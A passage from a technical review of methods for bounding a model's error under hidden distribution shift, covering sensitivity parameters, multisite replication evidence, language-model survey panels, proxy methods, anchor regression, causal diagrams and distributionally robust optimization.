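For example, reweighting by message length raises the estimated error rate from 7.2% to 12%. If length had not been recorded, the estimate would have stayed at 7.2% and missed this 1.67-fold rise. If a hidden variable raised errors by the same factor again at each length, Γ would be 1.67 and the worst-case error rate would be 20%. This calculation needs labelled source cases and the lengths of the target messages, but no target labels.

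The value of Γ depends on which ratio it limits. In the same example, long messages become 2.5 times as common, so an analyst who limits the density ratio of U, rather than that of the outcome, should set Γ to 2.5.

McClean and colleagues identify three choices behind any such yardstick: how to measure influence, which variables to leave out, and how to combine the results. Most researchers leave out one variable at a time, which can mislead when several variables carry the same information. If the file has both word count and character count, dropping either one changes almost nothing, because the other still records the length. Leaving out the whole group avoids this problem.

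To combine the results, researchers usually take the largest or the average. If five variables hide changes of 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.5, the largest is 2.5 and the average is about 1.5. An analyst can manipulate the average by recording ten irrelevant variables, which will bring it close to 1. McClean and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that a researcher could pick variables that make a result look robust. They offer no rule against it, because the right choice depends on the data and the subject.

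### Putting the yardstick into the model

Researchers usually make this comparison after the sensitivity analysis, and they rarely allow for the fact that the yardstick is itself an estimate. A calibrated sensitivity model makes the comparison part of the assumption:

hidden influence ≤ k × M,

where M is the measured influence of the recorded variables. The sensitivity parameter is now k, a ratio. Setting k = 1 assumes that what is missing matters no more than the chosen recorded variables do, and k = 2 allows it to matter twice as much.

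McClean and colleagues work out three versions for treatment effects. The simplest measures influence by the change in the estimated effect. If ψ is the estimate with all the recorded variables and ψ₋ⱼ is the estimate without variable j, the true effect lies within

ψ ± k × max |ψ − ψ₋ⱼ|,

where the maximum is over the recorded variables. The same arithmetic works for an error rate in a new population. Dropping length changes the estimate by 4.8 percentage points, so k = 1 gives an upper bound of 16.8%. That is lower than the 20% above, although both figures assume a hidden variable "as influential as length". One reads the influence as a difference in points and the other as a ratio, and nothing in the data favours either.

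Another version builds on Rosenbaum's model and limits how much a hidden variable can change the odds of treatment. Here k multiplies the logarithm of the largest odds ratio, which raises the ratio itself to the power k. If the most influential recorded variable can triple a person's odds of treatment, k = 2 allows a hidden variable to multiply them by nine.

The third version limits an average squared difference in outcomes. Because the definition applies k to squared differences, the allowance in the published bounds should grow with √k, but the paper mistakenly multiplies it by k. For k above 1, this only makes the range wider than necessary, but for k below 1 it makes the range too narrow. At k = 1/4, the range is half the correct width.

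Allowing for sampling error in M, rather than treating M as known, can make the final confidence interval wider or narrower. It can be narrower because the errors in ψ and M can partly cancel. For example, suppose the estimate rises from ψ to ψ₋ⱼ when the analyst drops the most influential variable. At k = 1, the upper bound is then ψ + (ψ₋ⱼ − ψ) = ψ₋ⱼ, so its sampling error is that of ψ₋ⱼ, which may be smaller than that of ψ.

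All three versions require M to be greater than zero, because an M of zero would rule out any hidden influence. The advice model fails this condition because its messages look the same in the source and target. Dropping any recorded feature therefore changes nothing, and the bound is 10% for every value of k.

### When the hidden variable is unlike anything on file

One objection to benchmarking is that a hidden variable need not resemble any recorded one. In the calibrated model, the analyst can respond by making k as large as they like. M is the unit of measurement, and "three times as influential as age" is easier to argue about than "Γ = 2.4". McClean and colleagues recommend that researchers think carefully about how they extrapolate from recorded variables to missing ones, and interpret every result with that extrapolation in mind.

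This reply is strong when experts chose what to record. Lenders collect income and past defaults because these predict default, so a missing fact with three times their influence would be surprising. The reply is much weaker when the records hold whatever was easy to log. A chatbot's logs may contain the length, language and time of each message but nothing about the user's tone, which changed the models' medical advice in Gourabathina and colleagues' experiment. Message length or time of day would be a poor yardstick for a variable like tone.

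Benchmarking also cannot measure the effect of something that never varies in the source, such as whether a case is a test. An analyst can drop length because the source has both short and long messages, but a variable with only one value leaves nothing to drop. The recorded variables still produce a finite benchmark, which is falsely reassuring. An evaluator who suspects such a variable has to collect cases in which it takes its other value.

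### What 680 replications suggest

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler instead ask whether the shift analysts can see predicts the size of the shift they can't.

Their data come from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments. In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories tested hypotheses about moral judgment on 29 populations. In Many Labs 1, 36 sites tested 13 classic and contemporary findings, including the effect of framing a choice as a gain or a loss and sex differences in implicit attitudes towards mathematics. Together, the two projects supply 680 studies at 65 sites, covering 25 hypotheses. The recorded covariates include age, gender, education, income and political ideology.

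For each hypothesis, Jin and colleagues take every pair of sites and treat one as the source and the other as the target. They pretend to know only the covariates at the target, predict the effect there, and compare the prediction with the target laboratory's estimate. The true effect at each site is unknown, so they judge each method by how often its 95% prediction intervals contain the target's estimate.

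Intervals that assume no shift contained their target too rarely, even though the laboratories were following the same protocol. Jin and colleagues adjusted for covariates in two standard ways, using a doubly robust estimate and a form of reweighting called entropy balancing, but the intervals still missed the target too often. Hidden differences between the sites were therefore large enough to matter.

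The new finding concerns how large they were. The preprint, *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), puts the visible and hidden shifts on a common scale by dividing each by the relevant spread in the source:

covariate measure = difference in the covariates' averages ÷ the covariates' standard deviation

conditional measure = effect difference left after adjustment ÷ standard deviation of what the covariates leave unexplained.

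On this scale, the conditional shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift. Jin and colleagues report that this pattern became clear only after they had standardized the two shifts. It is compatible with the welfare-to-work result, because a shift that is small in standard deviations can still be large in points. Suppose the covariates move by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation changes the effect by 1 point. They then explain 0.5 points of the difference. If the unexplained part of the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points and moves by 0.3 standard deviations, it contributes 6 points. The covariates then explain about 8% of the total difference, even though the conditional shift (0.3) is smaller than the covariate shift (0.5).

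Jin and colleagues then used the pattern to build prediction intervals. One version assumes that the conditional shift is no larger than the covariate shift, and another uses knowledge of the two shifts' relative strength. These intervals had valid coverage and were substantially shorter than those from worst-case bounds. The worst-case intervals were also valid, but only after they set the strength of the bounds using data that an analyst would not have in practice, which they call unrealistic.

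### Why random shifts are smaller than worst-case ones

A model of random shifts explains both results. It assumes that two populations differ in many small, random ways that favour no particular direction, whereas worst-case bounds assume that every difference pushes the result the same way.

Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of patient, and a model is always wrong about ten of them and always right about the rest, so its error rate is 10%. In a new population, each kind becomes 50% more common or 50% less common, roughly at random. The increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the error rate typically moves by about 1.5 percentage points. In the worst case, all ten kinds the model gets wrong become more common, and the error rate rises by 5 points. With 10,000 kinds, 1,000 of which the model gets wrong, the typical movement shrinks to 0.15 points, but the worst case is still a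 rise of 5 points.

If accidents of this sort affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike, the movement in the recorded ones shows how strong the accidents are. An analyst can then predict roughly how far the unrecorded ones have moved.

The model also explains why the conditional measure tends to be the smaller of the two in these experiments. Part of the unexplained variation comes from the random assignment of people to treatment. It adds to the standard deviation in the denominator but cannot contribute to the shift in the numerator, because random assignment works the same way at every site.

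The rule is less safe for evaluating AI systems because an error rate does not rest on random assignment. Under the same model, the error rate's standardized conditional shift would typically be as large as the covariate shift. If that conditional shift follows a bell curve, it would exceed its typical size about a third of the time. In the message example before any hidden change, the share of long messages rises by 0.75 standard deviations, and the errors that length does not explain have a standard deviation of 25 points. The rule would then allow the error rate to rise about 19 points above the reweighted estimate of 12%, to 31%, which corresponds to a Γ of about 2.6. If the random model holds, 31% is closer to an ordinary bad case than to an upper limit. A single recorded variable is in any case a rough guide to the strength of the accidents.

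Jin and colleagues restrict their conclusions to settings like multisite replications, where researchers try to keep everything the same but differences arise anyway. The conclusions don't cover cases where one site deliberately recruits students while another recruits middle-aged people, or where a laboratory changes the experimental materials on purpose. The finding has some breadth because the two projects recruited their sites differently. Pipeline's leader invited laboratories with suitable participants, while Many Labs 1 accepted laboratories that volunteered. But both projects consist of psychology experiments, and nobody in either was trying to make a prediction fail.

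Many changes that worry AI evaluators are deliberate. A company may launch a product for a new group of customers, and attackers look for inputs that the tests missed. *MATH-Perturb* also deliberately kept the visible shift small in its hard problems and made the hidden one large.

### Language models as survey respondents

Tigre and Souto apply the idea to language models that stand in for people in surveys. A company might ask a model to answer as 10,000 imaginary customers instead of interviewing real ones. The source is the model's answers, the target is the real customers' answers, and X is each person's demographic profile. Covariate shift occurs if the simulated panel has a different demographic mix from the real customers, and conditional shift occurs if the model answers differently from real customers with the same profile.

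Their checks begin with overlap. They weight the imaginary customers to match the real ones and calculate the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

Dividing this by the number of imaginary customers gives roughly 1/ν², the inverse of the overlap measure in Lin and colleagues' bound. A value near 1 means the two groups look alike. Two further checks are whether different language models rank groups of customers in the same order, and whether the models' answers track those of real people within each group. Only the last check needs human answers.

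Tigre and Souto propose two uses for the finding from the 680 studies. Poor overlap would be an early warning that the answers are probably wrong too. The size of the covariate shift would also cap Γ in a sensitivity analysis. Γ is the largest difference, at any profile, between the model's average answer and people's. In their invented example, a promotion seems to raise purchases by three points, but a plausible hidden shift of five points could turn that into a two-point fall. The company should therefore wait for more human data.

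Neither use has been tested. Tigre and Souto promise to examine the early warning on survey data, but the section they point to contains no such analysis. The cap also lacks a unit conversion. Its Γ is measured in points on the survey's scale, while an effective sample size has no units, so an analyst would first have to standardize both shifts, as Jin and colleagues did. Tigre and Souto list the transfer to language models as a limitation, because training can give a model's answers a shared pattern that random accidents would not produce.

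Their own results show how the early warning can fail. They compared the answers of 2,286 people in the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large political survey, with those that Falcon-40B, an older language model, gave for the same demographic profiles. The overlap was nearly perfect, at 0.954. Yet on a scale from 0 to 100, the model underestimated Democrats' warmth towards the Democratic Party by about 19 points and overestimated Republicans' warmth towards it by 3. Conditional shift accounted for about 97% of the total error.

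In a second dataset, GPT-4.1-mini imitated 2,058 people, again with matching profiles. It estimated the purchase rate for a set of groceries at 43.1%, against a true rate of 44.1%, and its answers had a correlation of 0.86 with people's. On the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, the correlation was about 0.39. The covariate shift was zero for both tasks, so it could not have predicted which one the model would get wrong. Jin and colleagues' warning applies to designs like this one, which match the profiles on purpose, but companies are likely to build such panels the same way.

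Tigre and Souto tested a correction for people who do not answer a survey. They hid some of the real human answers, then tried to recover the overall average from the remaining answers, the demographic profiles and the model's predictions. When the chance of answering depended only on recorded information, the average error on the political scale was at most 0.03 points. When it depended on the hidden answer itself, the estimates were 5.3 to 5.7 points too high, and the 95% intervals contained the true average in at most 0.4% of 1,000 runs. The researchers chose how strong this dependence was, so the experiment does not show how strong it is in real surveys.

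The political data also show how much a benchmark depends on which variable was recorded. Tigre and Souto regress people's answers on the model's within each group, where a slope of 1 is ideal and anything from 0.5 to 1.5 passes. Every age group passed, with slopes from 0.61 to 0.98, but every party group failed, with slopes from −0.004 to 0.274. Some of this drop is expected, because party accounts for much of the variation in these answers and leaves less within each group for the model to track. But the errors also changed direction between Democrats and Republicans, and an analyst with data on age but not party would have had no sign of this.

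## What extra information makes the bounds narrower?

With Γ = 3, an analyst can conclude only that the advice model's error rate in the target is between 3.3% and 30%. A smaller Γ would narrow this range but requires a stronger assumption. The analyst can instead collect information related to U, such as traces of U in other records, data from several sources, knowledge of what can change, or measurements from the target itself. Each of these requires a new assumption, which can also be false.

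### Recorded traces of the hidden variable

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about U. The clinic's form may not ask about the medicine, but if the medicine often causes a dry mouth, a record of that symptom is a proxy, W. Proxy methods rely on the latent-shift assumption, which Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, take from earlier work by Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and others. Only the distribution of U changes, and everything else behaves as before at each value of U:

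P(U) ≠ Q(U), but P(X, W, Y | U) = Q(X, W, Y | U).

The change in U can be of any size, as long as overlap holds for U.

Suppose 70% of patients on the medicine and 10% of the others report a dry mouth, and the analyst has labelled cases from two hospitals.

| | On the medicine (unrecorded) | Dry mouth | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 20% | 22% | 10% |
| Hospital B | 40% | 34% | 15% |
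| Target | 60% | 46% | unknown |

Dry mouth is 12 percentage points more common in hospital B than in hospital A, and the error rate is 5 points higher. In the target, dry mouth is another 12 points more common, so the error rate should be another 5 points higher, at 20%. This is the true rate, and the analyst found it without learning who takes the medicine or how often it causes dry mouth. Treating dry mouth as an ordinary input and reweighting hospital A's cases would give only 13%, because dry mouth is an imperfect sign of who takes the medicine.

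The general version of this line through two points is a bridge function, m, which satisfies

E[Y | x] = Σ_w m(w, x) · P(w | x)

in every source. Under the right conditions, the same m holds in the target, where the analyst applies it to the target's own proxies. As *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) explains, such methods typically correct for the hidden variable without trying to reconstruct it.

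Tsai and colleagues prove that m is unique if the sources and the proxy's categories each number at least as many as the values of U, and if they also differ enough from one another. If U is continuous, no finite number of sources is enough in general, and they construct a case in which m fits every source but fails in a new population. Their method still worked well in experiments with a continuous U and only two sources.

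A single source can be enough if the records also contain a "concept", a variable that carries the whole direct effect of X on Y. With knee X-rays, the concepts might be clinical features visible in the image, while the outcome is the severity of the disease and the proxies are the patient's medical history. The target records must include concepts and proxies, and the inputs and concepts must vary enough with U. The advice model's messages alone could not meet this last condition, because if they differed between patients who do and don't take the medicine, their distribution would have changed when use of the medicine tripled.

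Proxies require extra data collection in both populations, and they mislead if their relationship to the unobserved variable differs between the populations. Suppose staff at the target clinic ask every patient about dry mouth, while the two hospitals recorded it only when patients complained. If this raises the recorded rate by 10 points, the estimated error rate rises by about 4 points solely because of the difference in recording. If the clinic instead recorded dry mouth less consistently than the hospitals, the estimated error rate would be too low.

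Another problem is that a proxy may not separate all the values of U. In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026), the example is an expert who inspects drones and gives the same grade to manufacturers whose quality they can't tell apart. The paper groups values of U that produce the same distribution of proxies into "latent equivalent classes". In each environment z, the proxy's distribution is then a mixture over these classes:

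P(W | x, z) = Σ_j π_j(x, z) · P_j(W),

where π_j is the share of class j. Rahiminasab and colleagues prove that the best target predictor can still be unique if the sources mix the classes in sufficiently different ways. This takes as many distinct sources as there are classes, which may be far fewer than the values of U. Because expert judgments are expensive, they also give an algorithm that chooses which cases the expert should assess. It had a lower mean squared error than earlier methods on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

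The result also requires that any difference in U that matters for the outcome shows up as a difference between classes. Suppose that two medicines cause dry mouth equally often, but the model errs on 20% of patients who take the first and 40% of those who take the second. If the patients on medication at both hospitals are evenly split between the two medicines, their average error rate is 30% and every figure in the table stays the same. If all the patients on medication in the target take the second medicine, the target's true error rate is 26%, but the estimate is still 20%. Rahiminasab and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this condition directly. They suggest checking whether better proxies or more varied sources improve predictions in the target, but that requires labelled target cases.

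### Several sources and the ways they differ

Anchor regression needs neither a proxy nor any data from the target. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, start from a recorded variable A, the anchor, that comes from outside the system and makes the source data vary. It might be the hospital, the year or the batch of an experiment. They fit a linear model with coefficients b by minimizing

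E[((Id − P_A)(Y − Xᵀb))²] + γ · E[(P_A(Y − Xᵀb))²].

Here Y − Xᵀb is the prediction error, Id leaves it unchanged, and P_A replaces it with the part that A predicts linearly. If A is the hospital, that part is each hospital's average error. The first term measures errors within hospitals, and the second measures how far the hospitals' average errors are from zero.

The tuning parameter γ is different from Γ. The method is ordinary least squares at γ = 1 and does not use the differences between hospitals at γ = 0. As γ grows, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, a standard way to estimate causal effects. This makes each hospital's average error smaller but allows larger errors within hospitals.

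Suppose that two models predict the length of a hospital stay, and each overestimates at one hospital and underestimates at the other.

| | Squared error within hospitals | Average error at each hospital | Objective at γ = 1 | Objective at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | ±1 day | 5 | 8 |
| Model 2 | 5 | ±0.5 days | 5.25 | 6 |

Model 1 has the lower least-squares error, but model 2 has the lower anchor regression objective with γ = 4. If a new hospital differs from the average in the same way as these two but twice as much, model 1's average error there doubles to 2 days and its mean squared error is 4 + 2² = 8. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear system, the anchor regression objective equals the worst expected loss over shifts up to a given strength. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes γ as the factor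 by which the analyst multiplies the variation seen in the data. The factor applies to squared distances, so γ = 4 covers shifts twice as large as those between the sources.

These shifts can include shifts in U. Unlike an instrumental variable, an anchor may affect the outcome directly, through hidden variables, or both. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) requires only that nothing else in the system influences the anchor. As a result, the coefficients may not be causal effects, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants stable predictions.

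The protection covers only the directions in which the sources differ. If 20% of patients take the medicine at one hospital and 40% at the other, each is 10 points from the midpoint of 30%. A target where 60% take it is 30 points from the midpoint, so covering it would require γ = 9 if the medicine acted linearly. But if both hospitals had the same share of patients on the medicine and differed only in age, no value of γ would cover that target. The guarantee is also limited to shifts that add to the variables, and doesn't cover changes in the coefficients that link them.

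### A diagram of what may change

Experts may know which parts of a system can change without knowing how far a variable will move. They can record those parts in a selection diagram, which is a causal diagram with an extra node S for each source. An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ in the target. The mechanism includes the variable's unrecorded causes, so if the distribution of U changes, every variable that U directly affects gets an arrow.

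Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, give an example in which a change in the distribution of an unobserved variable reverses which treatment is better. The variable, U, stands for unrecorded factors such as diet and exercise. Patients do well only with a blood pressure drug if U = 0, and only without it if U = 1. In Houston, 40% have U = 1, so 60% do well with the drug and 40% without it. In Boston, 70% have U = 1, so 30% do well with the drug and 70% without it. These figures assume that the outcome depends only on blood pressure. The published formula for the outcome also includes a second drug and does not give these figures.

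The diagram and the source data may limit the target loss even when they don't determine it. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) search through every set of causal models that reproduces the source data and keeps mechanisms the same across populations wherever the diagram has no S arrow. The largest target loss among them is a tight upper bound. For a few discrete variables, finding it is a finite optimization problem. For larger systems, they represent each mechanism with a neural network, share parameters between populations for the unchanged mechanisms, and train the networks to fit the source data while making the target loss as large as possible.

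The main example has ten causes, C, each either 0 or 1. The outcome Y is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, except that a hidden variable U flips Y in 20% of cases. W copies U almost perfectly in the sources but is random in the target. Z copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise. The mechanisms of C and W may change, but those of Y and Z may not.

| Predictor uses | Source 1 error | Source 2 error | Target error | Worst case found | Worst case the diagram allows |
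|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and W | 1% | 4% | 49% | 90% | close to 100% |
| C only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% | 5% | close to 10% |

The first predictor has the lowest error in the sources because W reveals U, but it fails when W becomes random. The second uses only the direct causes of Y, so it is completely stable, but its error is never below 20%. The third uses an effect of Y, which many methods would discard as a non-causal feature, yet it does almost as well as possible in all three populations. Stability depends on which mechanisms change, and the mechanism that produces Z stays the same here.

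The last column follows from the rules of the example. If W became the opposite of U, the first predictor would always be wrong. If an odd number of the causes were always 1 and W copied U perfectly, W would always be the opposite of Y, and Z would be wrong 10% of the time. The diagram permits both changes, so the numerical search missed the true worst case for two of the three predictors. The theorem guarantees a valid bound only if the search finds the maximum, and a search that stops early gives a bound that is too low.

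Jalaldoust and colleagues also train classifiers by repeatedly finding a target where the current classifier does badly and adding data from it to the training set. They tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, where colour predicts the label in the sources but may not in the target. Their classifier had a worst-case error of about 25%, which is the best possible, compared with about 95% for an ordinary classifier. They note that the comparison isn't direct, because only their method had access to the diagram.

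The main drawback is having to draw the diagram. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement restricts the method to a narrow class of problems, since text and images are hard to describe in causal terms. A missing arrow can also invalidate the bound. If Z began to copy W half of the time, the third predictor's error in the target would rise to about 25%.

An arrow also doesn't show the size of a change. In the advice model, the medicine affects whether the advice is wrong, so the S arrow points at the outcome itself, and the diagram alone allows an error rate of up to 100%. Narrowing that range would still require a limit such as Γ on the marked mechanism. Diagrams help more when the hidden change affects other variables but not the outcome's own mechanism.

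### A few labels from the target

The most direct way to narrow the bounds is to label some target cases. If an expert checks the model's advice for 100 randomly chosen target patients and finds 20 errors, the target error rate is probably between 12% and 28%. This range is narrower than the one from Γ = 3 and requires no assumption about U. With 400 patients, the margin shrinks to about 4 percentage points either way. Labelling takes the expert's time and has to wait until outcomes are known. The sample must also be random, because otherwise unobserved variables could influence which patients are checked. If the target population later changes, the labels will be out of date.

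Training a new model usually takes many more labels than estimating one error rate. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, study when source data can reduce the number of labels needed for training. In one example, the outcome Y is X₁ − X₂ plus noise in the source population and X₃ − X₂ plus noise in the target, modulo 10. The distribution of Y given any subset of the inputs changes between populations, but the subtraction mechanism stays the same. An analyst who knows which inputs matter in each population can therefore learn subtraction from the source and apply it in the target without any target labels.

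Without this knowledge, their algorithm builds many candidate predictors from source mechanisms and uses a small labelled target sample to choose among them. It learns quickly when a short combination of source mechanisms reproduces the target. When the outcome's mechanism is new, the source data do not help, and the learner needs enough target labels to estimate it from scratch. If two relevant inputs and the outcome each take ten values, the learner must estimate a table of 1,000 probabilities. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume no unobserved confounders in their main results. They count a change in an outcome's unrecorded causes as a new mechanism, so a hidden shift like the one in the advice model would require learning the outcome's mechanism from scratch.

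### A related measurement from the target

Sometimes the target data lack the outcome but include something close to it. Lee, Jeon and Yang (2026), in *Bridge-Anchored Partial Identification of a Target Mean under Outcome-Model Drift*, consider two groups of children in a US early childhood programme. Researchers recorded the earlier group's kindergarten mathematics scores but stopped following the later group after preschool. Both groups took preschool tests in mathematics, literacy and executive function. Lee and colleagues call these tests bridges, but they are measurements, unlike the bridge functions of proxy methods.

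They divide the hidden change into a part that also moves the bridges, which the data determine, and a remainder that does not, which the analyst has to limit. When scores follow bell curves, the first part has a simple form. If preschool scores are 0.3 standard deviations lower than the children's recorded characteristics predict, the estimated kindergarten average is lower by 0.3 of its own standard deviations. The remaining range has a width of

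2 · κ · σ · (1 − R²),

where κ is the assumed limit on the remainder and σ is the outcome's standard deviation among children with the same characteristics. R² is the share of that leftover variation that the bridges explain. With κ = 0.3 and σ = 10 points, the range is 1.5 points either way if R² is 50%, and 0.6 points if it is 80%. A larger sample does not narrow it, but a bridge more closely related to the outcome does.

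In simulations where the bridges captured the whole hidden change, the usual correction for recorded characteristics was off by 3.75 points. An interval centred on that estimate had to be 7.8 points wide to contain the truth reliably. The new method's 95% interval was 2.1 points wide and contained the truth in 99.9% of runs. When the part of the hidden change that the bridges missed was twice the assumed limit, the interval contained the truth in 34% of runs.

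Lee and colleagues also simulated targets that break the model's other assumptions. The table shows how often the estimated range, before any allowance for sampling error, contained the true average.

| What changed in the target | Range contained the truth |
|---|---|
| Only what the model allows | 92% |
| Shape of the outcome's distribution, with the same mean and variance | 94% |
| Spread of the outcome, with the bridges moving 30% too little or too much | 1% or 12% |
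| Correlation between bridge and outcome, from 0.5 to 0.15 or 0.8 | 0.3% or 15% |
| Share with an unrecorded exposure, from 50% to 30% | 57% |
| Share with an unrecorded exposure, from 50% to 10% | 2% |

The exposure is a hidden variable that affects the outcome but not the bridges, so κ has to cover its whole effect, and 0.3 was too small. Even so, in every row the centre of the range was closer to the truth than the usual correction was.

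That advantage disappears when the measurement changes. Lee and colleagues simulated a target where outcomes did not change but the bridge tests gave scores 0.2 standard deviations too high. When only one of the three tests was off, a check for disagreement between them detected the problem every time. When all three were off by the same amount, the check raised an alarm in 6% of runs, about its normal false alarm rate. The method treated the error as a real improvement and overestimated the average outcome by 0.6 points, and its range contained the true value in only 34% of runs. The usual correction, which ignores the bridge tests, was right on average.

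## How does sensitivity analysis differ from distributionally robust optimization?

Proxies, extra sources and target labels all take work to collect. Someone who has only source data can still look for a model that does tolerably well in every population the target might plausibly be. This is distributionally robust optimization, or DRO:

min over f of max over Q in B of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

B is a set of possible target distributions, called the ambiguity set or uncertainty set. The inner maximum finds the distribution in B on which a given model performs worst, and the outer minimum picks the model whose worst case is least bad.

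### Three ways to draw the set

The most common sets are balls around the source distribution P. An f-divergence ball contains every Q for which

E_P[φ(w)] ≤ r,

where w is the density ratio, r is the radius, and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. (The "f" in the name is this φ, not the model.) Different functions penalize large ratios differently, and this can matter as much as the radius. In the advice model, the share of patients on the unmentioned medicine rises from 20% to 60%. The table gives the smallest set of each kind that covers this change, and the highest error rate it then allows for a model with a source error of 10%.

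| Limit on | φ(w) | Radius needed | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | none (w itself has a cap) | 3 | 30% |
| Chi-square divergence | (w − 1)² | 1 | 40% |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence | w log w | 0.38 | 44% |
| Total variation | half the gap between w and 1 | 0.4 | 50% |

The true target error is 20% in every row. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, warns that the choice of set, not only its radius, determines which shift a model is protected against.

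All these sets reweight source cases, so they cannot contain a kind of case that the source lacks, but Wasserstein balls can. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that source cases must move to match the target, given a chosen way to measure the distance between two cases. If every case the model gets right is at least 2 units from any case it gets wrong, a radius of 0.2 lets at most 10% of cases change from right to wrong, so the error rate can rise from 10% to at most 20%. The distance between cases is hard to choose. The medicine changes no messages, so a ball that only lets messages move would not contain the new population. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, add that Wasserstein balls are hard to compute with and often need restrictions on the loss or on the distance between cases.

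Group DRO considers mixtures of known groups. No mixture can have a higher average loss than its worst group, so the method minimizes the loss in the worst group. If the clinic had recorded the medicine, group DRO would try to reduce the 30% error rate among patients who take it. Without that record, the analyst can only group patients by something else, and a grouping unrelated to the medicine would show a 10% error rate in every group.

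### Where the two approaches coincide

A sensitivity analysis also looks for the worst distribution in a set. Bertsimas, Imai and Li (2022) prove in *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* that Tan's marginal sensitivity model is a DRO problem. They ask how treated people would have fared without treatment. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution made by reweighting the outcomes of the n untreated people with weights that add up to 1 and each lie between 1/(Γn) and Γ/n.

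In Barboza and colleagues' example, 78% of the untreated patients recovered. With Γ = 4, between 19.5% and 94.5% of the treated patients would have recovered without treatment. With treatment, 42% of them recovered, so the effect of treatment on them lies between −52.5 and +22.5 percentage points. The weights have the same limits as in Γ-biased sampling, because no untreated patient belongs to the treated group.

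Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models*, do the same for limits on average confounding. They replace Tan's cap on the odds ratio with a cap on the average of φ(odds ratio) at each recorded input. This average can be finite when Γ is not. For a bell-curved hidden trait that shifts the log-odds of treatment by 1 for each standard deviation, the KL version is about 0.41. (The paper gives 0.2, which is half the value of its own integral.)

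As with Γ, a limit on the change in U also limits the change in Y at the same X, if U affects Y in the same way in both groups. For f-divergences, this follows from the data-processing inequality. The range for the average outcome is then the solution to a DRO problem in which the change in X is known and the distribution of Y given X may vary within a ball. This range can be slightly too wide because the full model limits the divergence in both directions, while the DRO problem limits it in only one.

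The omitted variable bound for language models fits the pattern too. Lin and colleagues present it as DRO, and a few lines of algebra show what the set is. Start from the source after reweighting by α_s, the density ratio of the representation h(X). The full density ratio is α = α_s + d, where d is the hidden part of the change. It averages to zero among source cases with the same representation, so

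L_target = E_P[α · ℓ] = L_short + E_P[d · (ℓ − g_s)].

Subtracting the predicted loss g_s makes no difference, because g_s is constant wherever d averages to zero. Now let the hidden part have a mean square of at most r. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most σ√r, and it reaches that value when d is proportional to ℓ − g_s. The worst case is therefore

L_short + σ√r.

The mean square of α is ν² plus the mean square of d, so the definition of C_D makes r equal to C_D²ν². Substituting this gives L_short + C_D · σ · ν, which is the omitted variable bound with C_Y and the correlation both set to 1. Lowering C_Y shrinks the set because d can then correlate only with the part of the loss that U explains.

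If the two populations have the same distribution of h(X), then α_s = 1 and the mean square of d is the chi-square divergence from the source; otherwise it is a weighted version of that divergence. The chi-square divergence from the adjusted source divides each d² by α_s, so the omitted variable bound gives more weight than that divergence does to hidden changes at inputs that have become more common.

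The bound could exceed 100% for the advice model because the Cauchy-Schwarz step allows negative density ratios, which are impossible. In the worst case, correct answers get a weight of 1 − C_D/3, which is negative when C_D² exceeds 9. A DRO calculation that kept the weights at zero or above would give a bound of at most 100%.

### What still differs

The two methods can solve the same inner maximization, but people use them differently. Most DRO sets surround the joint distribution of X and Y, whereas a sensitivity analysis usually corrects for recorded changes first and limits only what remains. In the example of short and long messages, a joint chi-square ball just large enough to contain the target has a radius of 0.56 and a worst-case error rate of about 27%, even if nothing hidden changes and the true error rate is 12%. DRO users can also correct for recorded changes first, as Sahoo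 and colleagues do, but this isn't the default.

People also tend to choose the radius differently from Γ. A doctor can have a view on whether errors might more than double at the same recorded input, which Γ = 2 rules out, but few people have an opinion on whether a chi-square divergence of 0.56 is plausible. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that some DRO work sets the radius to cover sampling error alone, so it shrinks as the source data grow, although a hidden shift does not. Other users treat the radius as a tuning parameter and keep the value that scores best on held-out source data, which contain no information about how far away the target is. These are differences in practice, since a DRO radius can also come from benchmarking, and Γ has no advantage if it is chosen carelessly.

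The most important difference is the aim. Sensitivity analysis usually keeps the model fixed and reports the worst case, while DRO trains the model to minimize it. In training, too small a radius loses some robustness and too large a radius makes the model overcautious, but either can be acceptable if the model performs well. In evaluation, too large a radius gives a wide but valid range, while too small a radius gives a false guarantee. A model trained with DRO still needs to be evaluated, because even the smallest achievable worst case may be bad.

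### Holding some parts fixed

Two machine learning methods fall between sensitivity analysis and distributionally robust optimization. Like sensitivity analysis, they evaluate a fixed model, but they usually consider changes involving recorded variables.

Subbaswamy and colleagues ask the user to divide the variables into three groups: Z, whose distribution stays fixed; W, whose distribution given Z may change; and the rest, whose distribution given Z and W stays fixed. The method then finds the subsample with the highest average loss among those that contain a share s of the test cases and have the same distribution of Z as the full data. At a given Z, no value of W can become more than 1/s times as common as it is in the full data.

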